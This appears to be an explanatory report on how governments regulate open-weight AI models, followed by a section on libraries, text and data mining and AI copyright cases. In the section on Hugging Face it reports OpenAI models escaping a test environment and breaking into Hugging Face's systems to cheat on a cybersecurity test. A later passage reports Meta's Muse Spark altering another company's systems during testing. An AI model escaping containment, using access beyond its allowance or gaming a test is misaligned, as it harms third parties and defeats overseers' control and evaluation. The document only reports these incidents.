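A law that restricts GLM-5.3 but not the model on an archivist's laptop needs a rule for telling them apart. The European Union set one in 2023, and legislators in California and officials in Washington and Beijing have since tried others. None of these governments has banned open models in general, though American and Chinese officials both considered restrictions in the summer of 2026.

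### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, and its draft had no exemption for open source. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt most open-source components, but it still wanted to regulate foundation models (the large general models on which other companies build products), whatever their licence.

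Six organisations responded in a joint paper the next month: Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, Open Future and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data. They wanted the law to make clear that posting a component in a public repository does not count as selling a product. They also wanted the duties on foundation models to take account of how open developers work. In November France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. The French start-up Mistral, which publishes model weights, had lobbied for lighter rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, lobbied for binding rules.

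Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Developers of a general-purpose model do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model if they publish its weights, and information about its design and use, under a free and open-source licence. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

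The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also place a model below that limit in this category if it is capable enough. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Engineers estimate the number of calculations in a training run by multiplying the model's weights by the text fragments it is trained on, and then by six. Alibaba trained the 14-billion-weight Qwen3, one of the models that Weaver recommends to librarians, on about 36 trillion fragments. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a third of the limit. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion fragments. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, almost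 four times the limit.

So the Act separates the librarians' models from the largest ones fairly well, and it gave something to each group of lobbyists. The relief is modest, since it mainly saves paperwork. The limit is based on the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep getting more ability out of the same computing power. A company that publishes a high-risk model has to do nearly all its risk reduction before release.

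### Two letters and an American report

On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which disputes the idea that only tight company control can make AI safe. It now has 1,821 signatures. The signatories, who signed as individuals, include Jimmy Wales of the Wikimedia Foundation, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, Catherine Stihler of Creative Commons and Corynne McSherry of EFF. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and several people from Mistral signed too. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, also signed, a few weeks before his government proposed dropping binding rules for foundation models.

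The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models and that they themselves disagreed about how developers should release such models. They asked governments to invest in approaches "from open source to open science" but named no law they wanted passed or blocked. The governments at Bletchley Park took no position on open weights in their closing declaration.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked for public comments in February 2024. On 25 March a group of 23 organisations and 24 academics wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, about the study. Their letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), is on the Open Source Initiative's website. The signatories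 included Creative Commons, EFF, EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative. Library Futures, which campaigns for libraries' digital rights, was the only library organisation to sign, though the academics included Keith Webster, who runs the libraries at Carnegie Mellon University.

They asked the department to:

- sustain the benefits of open models;
- base policy on marginal risk;
- use narrow remedies, such as enforcing civil rights law, before broad limits on publishing weights;
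- find better signs of danger than the computing power used in training;
- consult the agencies for competition, civil rights and science as well as the national security ones.

For the second request they cited the marginal-risk paper by Kapoor and colleagues. The research was sound enough to cite, but they were partly citing their own work. Kapoor and some of his co-authors signed the letter, and Maffulli also co-wrote the paper.

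The NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, came out in July 2024 and mostly gave them what they wanted. The agency adopted marginal risk as its test and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence on their risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. Preparing to act matters more now than in 2024, because the tests of GLM-5.3 are the kind of evidence the agency lacked.

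Biden's officials kept to this approach when they wrote export controls. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but did not cover published weights (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Nothing has replaced it, and Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

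### California's SB 1047

Most leading American developers are based in California, so a state law there could have had much of the effect of a national one. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care that the model did not cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits, starting in 2026.

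The bill applied to both open and closed models, but it would have burdened open ones more, because a developer's duty of care extended to modified copies of its model unless somebody had spent at least $10 million on the modification. If Meta had published a covered model, and a stranger had spent $5,000 removing its safeguards and then used it to shut down a power grid, the state's attorney general could have sued Meta for failing to take reasonable care to prevent that. Unlike a company with a closed model, a company with an open one would have had no monitoring to cite in its defense.

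Wiener changed the bill several times to address open developers' concerns. An early version required companies to be able to shut down their models. Developers can't do that to copies other people have downloaded, so he limited the requirement to copies they controlled. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill anyway. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent joint comments about its effect on open development. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, supported it, as did many Hollywood actors. After amendments in August, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

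Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. That objection also applies to the European limit. It is a strange reason to have no limit at all, though Newsom promised to work with experts on another approach.

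The bill would not have covered any open model of the time. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 38% of the computing power that the bill specified. Opponents feared that companies like Meta might stop publishing the next generation of models if they could be sued over them. A year later Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents but does not stop anyone from publishing weights.

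### Encouragement in 2025

In the United States, the Trump administration replaced Biden's cautious neutrality on open models with support for them. In early 2025 it asked the public for advice on an AI Action Plan. The Open Source Initiative and the Apereo Foundation asked it to back open source AI, while OpenAI wanted the United States and its closest allies to prohibit Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. In the plan, published in July 2025, the administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised to create a supportive environment for open models, partly so that American ones would become the standard abroad. It told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points but did not ban them.

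European campaigners tried to turn the same anxiety about foreign dependence into public money. On 13 November 2025, shortly before a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, 45 organisations wrote to President Macron, Chancellor Merz and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The letter, which is also on the Open Source Initiative's website as *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), makes five requests:

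1. Public bodies should stop favouring proprietary products when they buy technology.
2. The EU should fund open source AI, for instance through a sovereign technology fund.
3. Publicly funded computing centres should reserve capacity for open projects.
4. Governments should make it easier to reuse public domain works and other data that is not sensitive.
5. Officials and businesses should get help in using open source AI.

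None of these requests concerns dangerous capabilities. The signatories mention security mainly as a benefit of openness, because outsiders can audit an open system. Libraries would gain from the fourth request, since many hold the public domain works it covers, but no library association signed. In January 2026 the Commission invited evidence for a strategy on open source, which is a step towards the funding the signatories wanted but far short of granting it.

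### Controls on Anthropic, then threats against Chinese models

The first American restriction of 2026 applied to closed models. In a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence to export Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. EFF opposed the order on free speech grounds.

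The order was unusual because it treated use of a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export. It worked at once because Anthropic could shut off access to the model, but the same letter would have changed very little if Anthropic had published the weights.

That became a practical problem the next month, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that one independent index ranked the model third in the world. Within about a week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List were possible. American companies need a licence to export to foreign organisations on that list.

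Officials objected here mainly to Moonshot's alleged theft of technology, rather than to cyberattacks or biological weapons. Even Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and so had a stake in the charge, doubted that distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance. Nathan Lambert also thought people overstated distillation's importance.

It is harder to establish who was asking for restrictions. Uren repeats a claim from Axios that the leading AI laboratories or their allies press officials every few months to outlaw open-weight models. Axios's source was one anonymous person close to the administration, and the allies could be almost anybody. A few days later, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. OpenAI's 2025 request about Chinese models is on the record, but in July 2026 the company signed a letter defending open weights.

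An attack on Hugging Face that month gave opponents of a ban their best example. Some OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse the attack, which meant showing a model real attack commands. The safeguards on the leading closed models interfered with this work because those models could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept its data in house, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. A company that hosts a closed model could keep its safeguards from obstructing defenders by vetting them in advance, as Anthropic does with Project Glasswing, but it could not as easily remove the need for them to send sensitive data to someone else.

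### The industry letter of July 2026

OpenAI and Nvidia signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July that Anthropic declined to join. The signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted officials to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, and to address the unlawful attempts with narrow rules. They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are very hard to trace.

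By August the list had grown to about 270 names, nearly all of them companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, along with chipmakers, cloud providers and investors. LM Studio and Ollama, whose free programs let librarians run models on their own computers, also signed. The most prominent non-profits on the list are Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation.

| | Joint Statement, October 2023 | Letter to US Commerce Department, March 2024 | European letter, November 2025 | Industry letter, August 2026 version |
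|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 1,821 people; the entries below cover the 82 whom Mozilla lists first | 23 organisations, 24 academics | 45 organisations | About 270 organisations, mostly companies |
| Mozilla | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EleutherAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Creative Commons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open Source Initiative | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wikimedia | Jimmy Wales | No | Three European bodies | No |
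| EFF | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Internet Archive | No | No | No | No |
| Library organisations | No | Library Futures | No | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | No | No | No | Yes |

Mozilla and EleutherAI are the only organisations with names in all four columns. No library association, Creative Commons body, Wikimedia body or Internet Archive representative appears on the 2026 list, and neither does the Open Source Initiative or EFF. Their absence doesn't show what they think. They may not have been invited, the letter may have been mainly for companies, or they may have preferred to speak for themselves. The Open Source Initiative published its own protest against restrictions on Chinese models the same month.

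Both the signatories and their requests changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the signatories wanted civil rights and competition agencies involved in decisions about weights, and talked about auditing AI for discrimination. In 2026 they talked about American leadership and the cost of AI to businesses, and defended distillation, which many of the signing companies use. Someone who reads only the later letter could easily think the case for open weights is purely commercial.

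### A safety review without open weights

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that let the government examine certain new models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies how the scheme would work. Under the voluntary scheme, companies submit a model if it is American, closed and shows "state-of-the-art" hacking ability on standard tests, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on American press accounts. The scheme excludes American open-weight models, although people familiar with it said the government might review them later if they made a leap in capability.

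The details come from leaks. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House has no plans to publish the framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) dates the news to a meeting between the White House and the largest technology companies. Xinhua reports that companies and officials may disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. A secret standard is a poor fit for a policy that favours openness, because neither open developers nor their critics can check which models the exemption covers.

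The most developed criticism came from Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks they were right to oppose those restrictions, because he considers banning open models a terrible idea. But he thinks the campaign went too far, because a company that publishes a model should have to reduce the model's risks, just as a company that hosts one does.

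His clearest example is Muse Spark, a family of models from Meta. During a security test of version 1.1, a closed model, the testing company mistakenly left the model connected to the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and under the exemption it would not have to submit that version for review, solely because anyone could download it.

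Testing an open model can be useful even though users can strip out its safeguards, because testers can remove them first and test how the model behaves without them, as safety researchers already recommend. A review of that kind would have more to find in an open model than in a closed one. MacCarthy answers the objection that testing removable safeguards is a waste of time by arguing that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. That is only partly convincing, because a company that hosts a model can refuse a customer's fine-tuning job, and a distilled copy is a different and usually weaker model.

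Amodei left open what should happen to a model that fails, and MacCarthy would ban it. He rejects the objection that a ban would be useless because copies would circulate anyway. He argues that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of those. Driving a model underground would make it much less attractive to ordinary users. Khawam also thinks controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

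How well this works depends on the size of the model. GLM-5.3 needs expensive hardware, so cloud companies could deny it to many amateurs, though not to a foreign government or a well-funded gang. A model small enough to run on a librarian's laptop can be passed around on a memory stick. If small models ever become dangerous enough to fail a test, the chokepoints will be least useful when they are most needed, and enforcement would have to reach into places like libraries.

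MacCarthy's last argument is that the exemption gives up bargaining power with China. He would make safety testing a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States, which he says would give China a reason to cooperate. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the day after his article appeared.

The White House has since said little to encourage or warn open developers. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security includes crypto but not open-weight AI. On 24 September, as President Xi arrived in Washington for a summit, Hedlin complained that what to do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention. That month, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

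### China's export controls

Chinese officials have more reason than American ones to like open weights, and more power to stop them. Cheung and Wang describe three benefits to China. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power, so it helps to have developers around the world improving Chinese models for free. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to models whose weights they have. Foreigners who distrust a Chinese company's servers may accept its weights. A Z.ai executive said that without openness "people just don't accept your API".

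Legal scholars in China have proposed limits that many Western safety researchers would recognise. At a round table that a court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers: registration for basic models, a security assessment and export controls for frontier models, and in principle no open release for technology that bears on national security. Huang Li, another scholar, wants to forbid publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems, a description that comes close to fitting GLM-5.3.

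In July Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that China's commerce ministry was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the talks to June and stresses that nobody had decided anything. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

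The public signals were friendlier. On 17 July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". The heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors to the conference that the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was about security and control, and that Xi ended by asking for better protection against losing control of AI. Webster thought Beijing had not decided whether to crack down. He doubted that fear of dissidents would prompt it to, since the government already watches its own internet closely. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more likely trigger.

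On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published draft rules that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of exports that need a licence or are forbidden. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules are meant partly to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Most AI would stay free to export, open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) confirms that the rules would not cover technology already public through open source. They would therefore not apply to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but could apply to each company's next release.

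*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises further details from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. China would forbid the export of large models trained on its most sensitive data, and restrict the export of those trained on data it calls important. The draft also sets three criteria for large models: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion weights, or capability in the world's top ten.

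Those thresholds would divide the models of summer 2026 oddly. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a sixth of the size limit. The computing limit is the one California chose for SB 1047, and Chinese companies, which have 5% as much computing power as America, may not often reach it. The ranking threshold is the most likely to matter, and Kimi K3 would have met it in July on the index that placed it third. The ranking is also the least predictable threshold, because a model's rank depends on which index officials use and what other companies have released that week. Its advantage over a fixed computing limit is that it keeps up with progress.

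Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, before the rules were final, and the public could comment until 15 November. The CCTV-linked account wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". If that is accurate, the first known decisions under the new system favoured openness. The wording also implies that a Chinese company now needs the state's permission to publish some of its weights worldwide. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued in a Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing is allowing the models to be released for now while making clear that it can stop them.

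Nearly everyone outside China who builds on open models has a stake in how Beijing uses that power, but no say in it. The visible lobbying is still in Washington. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its main argument was that these models lower the cost of AI across the economy.

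## Why do libraries defend text and data mining for AI training?

Library associations signed hardly any of the letters about open weights, but they firmly hold that developers should generally be free to train models on copyrighted works without asking the owners. This position helps AI companies that many librarians distrust. The associations defend it mainly because American law has no separate exception for text and data mining research. A historian who counts words in old newspapers and a company that trains a chatbot both rely on fair use, so a ruling against the company could also stop the historian.

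### Why computers have to copy what they read

A computer has to copy a newspaper to analyze it, while a person can read one in a library without copying anything. Suppose a historian wants to know when British newspapers started to write about "unemployment". The library photographs a century of pages, a program turns the pictures into text and saves it, and another program loads the text into memory to count the word. The resulting graph contains none of the newspapers' sentences, but each step makes a copy, and copyright gives owners control over copying even if no person reads the copy.

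Training a language model takes more copies. According to the law firm Finnegan's account of the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic copied each chosen book into a training set, made a cleaned version, converted that into tokens (numbers that stand for fragments of words) and copied the tokens repeatedly during training. The authors who sued also argued that the finished model kept compressed copies of their books, and the judge assumed for the purposes of his ruling that it did.

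### HathiTrust and Google Books

In 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several large libraries, including books still in copyright, without asking the rights holders. It gave the libraries digital copies of the books they had lent it. In 2008 a group of universities pooled their copies in a digital library called HathiTrust. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued Google in 2005 and HathiTrust in 2011.

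HathiTrust let anyone search the full text of more than ten million volumes. For a book in copyright, the search showed only the page numbers where a word appeared and how often it appeared on each. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York held that this was fair use. The judges called a searchable database "a quintessentially transformative use", meaning that it served a different purpose from the one the authors wrote for. They found that HathiTrust had to copy whole books for the search to be complete, and that the search did not harm the market for the books because a list of page numbers is no substitute for reading them.

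Google also showed short extracts, which made its case harder to defend. It displayed at most three per search, each about an eighth of a page, and permanently blocked parts of every book. The authors' side tried for weeks to piece books together from the extracts and never got more than 16% of a text. The same court ruled for Google in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2016. In the court's opinion, Judge Pierre Leval mentioned researchers who use the scans to track word use across centuries of writing.

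After these rulings, American libraries could copy a whole book for analysis as long as they gave the public information about the book rather than a substitute for it. Security mattered too, because a leaked collection of scans would be a substitute. HathiTrust lets scholars run programs on protected books inside a secure computing environment and export their results but not the text. Librarians call this non-consumptive research, and it closely resembles the structured access that safety researchers want for dangerous models.

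### The Library Copyright Alliance's position

The American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries speak on copyright through the Library Copyright Alliance. In a July 2023 post, *US Copyright Act Can Address AI without Amendment*, the Alliance complained that some policymakers seemed determined to create new legal frameworks or licensing regimes for AI, and it published a set of principles in response. *Library Copyright Alliance Principles for Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (Currier, 2024) reproduces the central principle, that copying works into a training database "generally is a fair use", based on "well-established precedent".

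The Alliance argued that developers train a large model on tens or hundreds of millions of works, so each work contributes almost nothing, and paying for each would be neither appropriate nor feasible. If a model produces something substantially similar to an existing book, the author can already sue under ordinary copyright law. The Alliance accepted that AI might put many people out of work, including writers, but wanted governments to respond with economy-wide measures such as retraining rather than through copyright.

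The precedents supported this position less directly than the Alliance suggested. HathiTrust gives people page numbers, while a chatbot gives them prose that might compete with the books it learned from. The point about tiny contributions explains why one author should not expect much money, but not why millions of authors together should get none. The Alliance's answer on copied outputs is stronger, because it distinguishes between learning from a novel and reciting it.

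The Library Copyright Alliance kept its position after courts had started to rule on AI. Its *Statement on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued in October, again defends existing copyright law as adequate. The Association of Research Libraries' *Research Library Collections and AI* (April 2026) summarizes the statement as saying that training on copyrighted works is fair use, without the qualifier "generally".

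### Bartz: training on books and keeping pirated ones

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used to train Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* names Books3, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror as sources. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

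On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that training Claude on authors' books was a fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" in his summary, quoted by Sookman (2025) in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. They worried that it would help people write competing ones, and Alsup compared that to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

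He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) explains that he did so because Anthropic destroyed each printed copy after scanning it, replacing the book with a searchable file without increasing the number of copies.

Alsup held that Anthropic's use of pirated books to build a permanent "central library" was not fair use. Anthropic had kept the books even after deciding never to train on some of them again. The extract in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) shows that he leaned towards a broader rule. He wrote that pirating a book one could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the pirate immediately uses it for training and then deletes it. But he did not need that rule to decide the case, because Anthropic had kept its copies. Loeb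 & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) notes that he distinguished older cases in which companies copied video games to make compatible products, because those companies had bought the games first.

So a developer in Anthropic's position could train on books it had bought, but could not build a collection from pirated ones, whatever its purpose. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Because the parties settled, no higher court will review Alsup's reasoning in this case.

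### Kadrey and the fear of a flooded market

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Llama. He also ruled for the company, but much more reluctantly than Alsup. Sookman (2025), in *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*, quotes his holding that, because Meta's use was so transformative, the authors "needed to win decisively" on market effects, but they had offered almost no evidence of any.

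Chhabria expected AI developers to lose many cases over what lawyers call market dilution if other authors brought proper evidence. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can produce new ones in minutes, and readers may buy those instead even if no sentence matches. This differs from the harm in the Google Books case, where the question was whether people would read the scans instead of the book. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) therefore says the authors' claim against Meta failed "at least for now".

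The judges also disagreed about piracy. Meta too had downloaded books from pirate sites, but Chhabria judged the downloads together with the training they were used for, whereas Alsup had treated building a library as a separate act. Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs is* lists dilution and piracy as the two main points where the rulings differ.

An appeals court will have to settle both. *US authors challenge Meta's 'shadow library' fair-use defense in proposed appeal* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the authors suing Meta asked for permission to appeal on whether downloading from pirate sites for AI training can be fair use. On 8 July, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria told them to wait until the question could reach the appeals court with other cases, in what he called a "tidy package".

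### ROSS, the first ruling from an appeals court

On 29 September 2026, the first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS's product was a search engine, not a chatbot, and was meant to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in each court decision.

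Montgomery-Reeves's (2026) opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* describes how ROSS trained its software. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". Its staff based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the trial court found that the contractor had plainly copied 2,243 of them. ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes. They typed a question and got back passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns.

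The court still found that the use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. ROSS had compared its prices with Westlaw's in its advertising, and some law firms had switched.

Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want wide readership, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the Third Circuit had misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can hardly be put any other way. There may be few ways to state briefly and accurately what a judge decided. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) treats the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies facing copyright suits in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach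 Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI. The court gave ROSS until 3 November to ask for a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026).

| Case | What the defendant copied | What users received | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HathiTrust, 2014 | Over 10 million library volumes | Page numbers and word counts | Fair use |
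| Google Books, 2015 | Over 20 million books | Short extracts | Fair use |
| Bartz, 2025 | Books for training Claude | New text | Training fair; keeping a pirated library not fair |
| Kadrey, 2025 | Books for training Llama | New text | Fair use, for lack of evidence of market harm |
| ROSS, 2026 | Westlaw headnotes | Passages from judges' opinions | Not fair use |

The result is slightly odd for libraries. ROSS's tool showed users no protected text, so it worked more like HathiTrust's search than like Claude, yet ROSS lost where Anthropic had won. Competition explains the difference. *ROSS* should not worry a scholar who maps the vocabulary of Victorian novels, because she competes with nobody, but a law library that trained its own search engine on Westlaw so it could cancel its subscription would have good reason to worry.

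### The European rules: who may mine and who may opt out

Training on protected works is generally illegal in the European Union unless a specific exemption applies (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The 2019 copyright directive contains two exemptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information".

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including publicly accessible libraries, museums and archives. They may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access, for example through a subscription. They may keep the copies in secure storage so that others can check the research. Rights holders cannot opt out, and Article 7 of the directive makes any contract term that contradicts Article 3 unenforceable.

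Anyone, including a company, may rely on Article 4 for any purpose, but the rights holder can opt out by expressly reserving the right to mine. For works on the web, the reservation has to be machine-readable so that a program collecting pages can recognise it. Article 7 does not protect Article 4, so a contract can still forbid commercial mining.

The directive predates ChatGPT, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether it covers training. Open Future's *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning and AI as public infrastructure* reads Article 3 as allowing libraries to train models on copyrighted works. In September 2024 a Hamburg court supported part of that view, in a case brought by a photographer whose picture LAION had copied while compiling a training set. The court ruled that LAION, as a non-profit doing research, could rely on Germany's version of Article 3, but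 the case concerned making a dataset, not training a model on it.

In November 2025, however, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover such copies. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT could recite the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Courts have also disagreed about how rightsholders can opt out of mining. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* contrasts a Hamburg court, which was open to an opt-out in ordinary language, with an Amsterdam court, which wanted a machine-readable one.

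The EU's Court of Justice has heard its first case about generative AI, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini. Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nobody has shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He answered them anyway and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits training.

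Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that Szpunar would attach two conditions. Developers must have lawful access, so they may not take texts from obviously illegal sources or break through technical barriers. They must also respect opt-outs. Websites usually opt out through robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should leave alone, but Szpunar would also accept a sentence in the terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

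Szpunar is stricter about chatbots that fetch a news article and retell it on request. This may infringe copyright if the chatbot bypassed a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that nobody needs the original, though anyone can still use the facts. The court often follows its advocates general but doesn't have to, and its judges have only started to deliberate.

### Licences that take the right away

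Libraries rent most of the journals, newspapers and databases they offer, so a clause in a licence can matter more to them than a court ruling. The Association of Research Libraries says it has complained since at least 2000 about licences that restrict fair use. The Library Copyright Alliance's *Library Licenses for Digital Content Undermine Library Rights and Public Policy* (2023) makes the same complaint.

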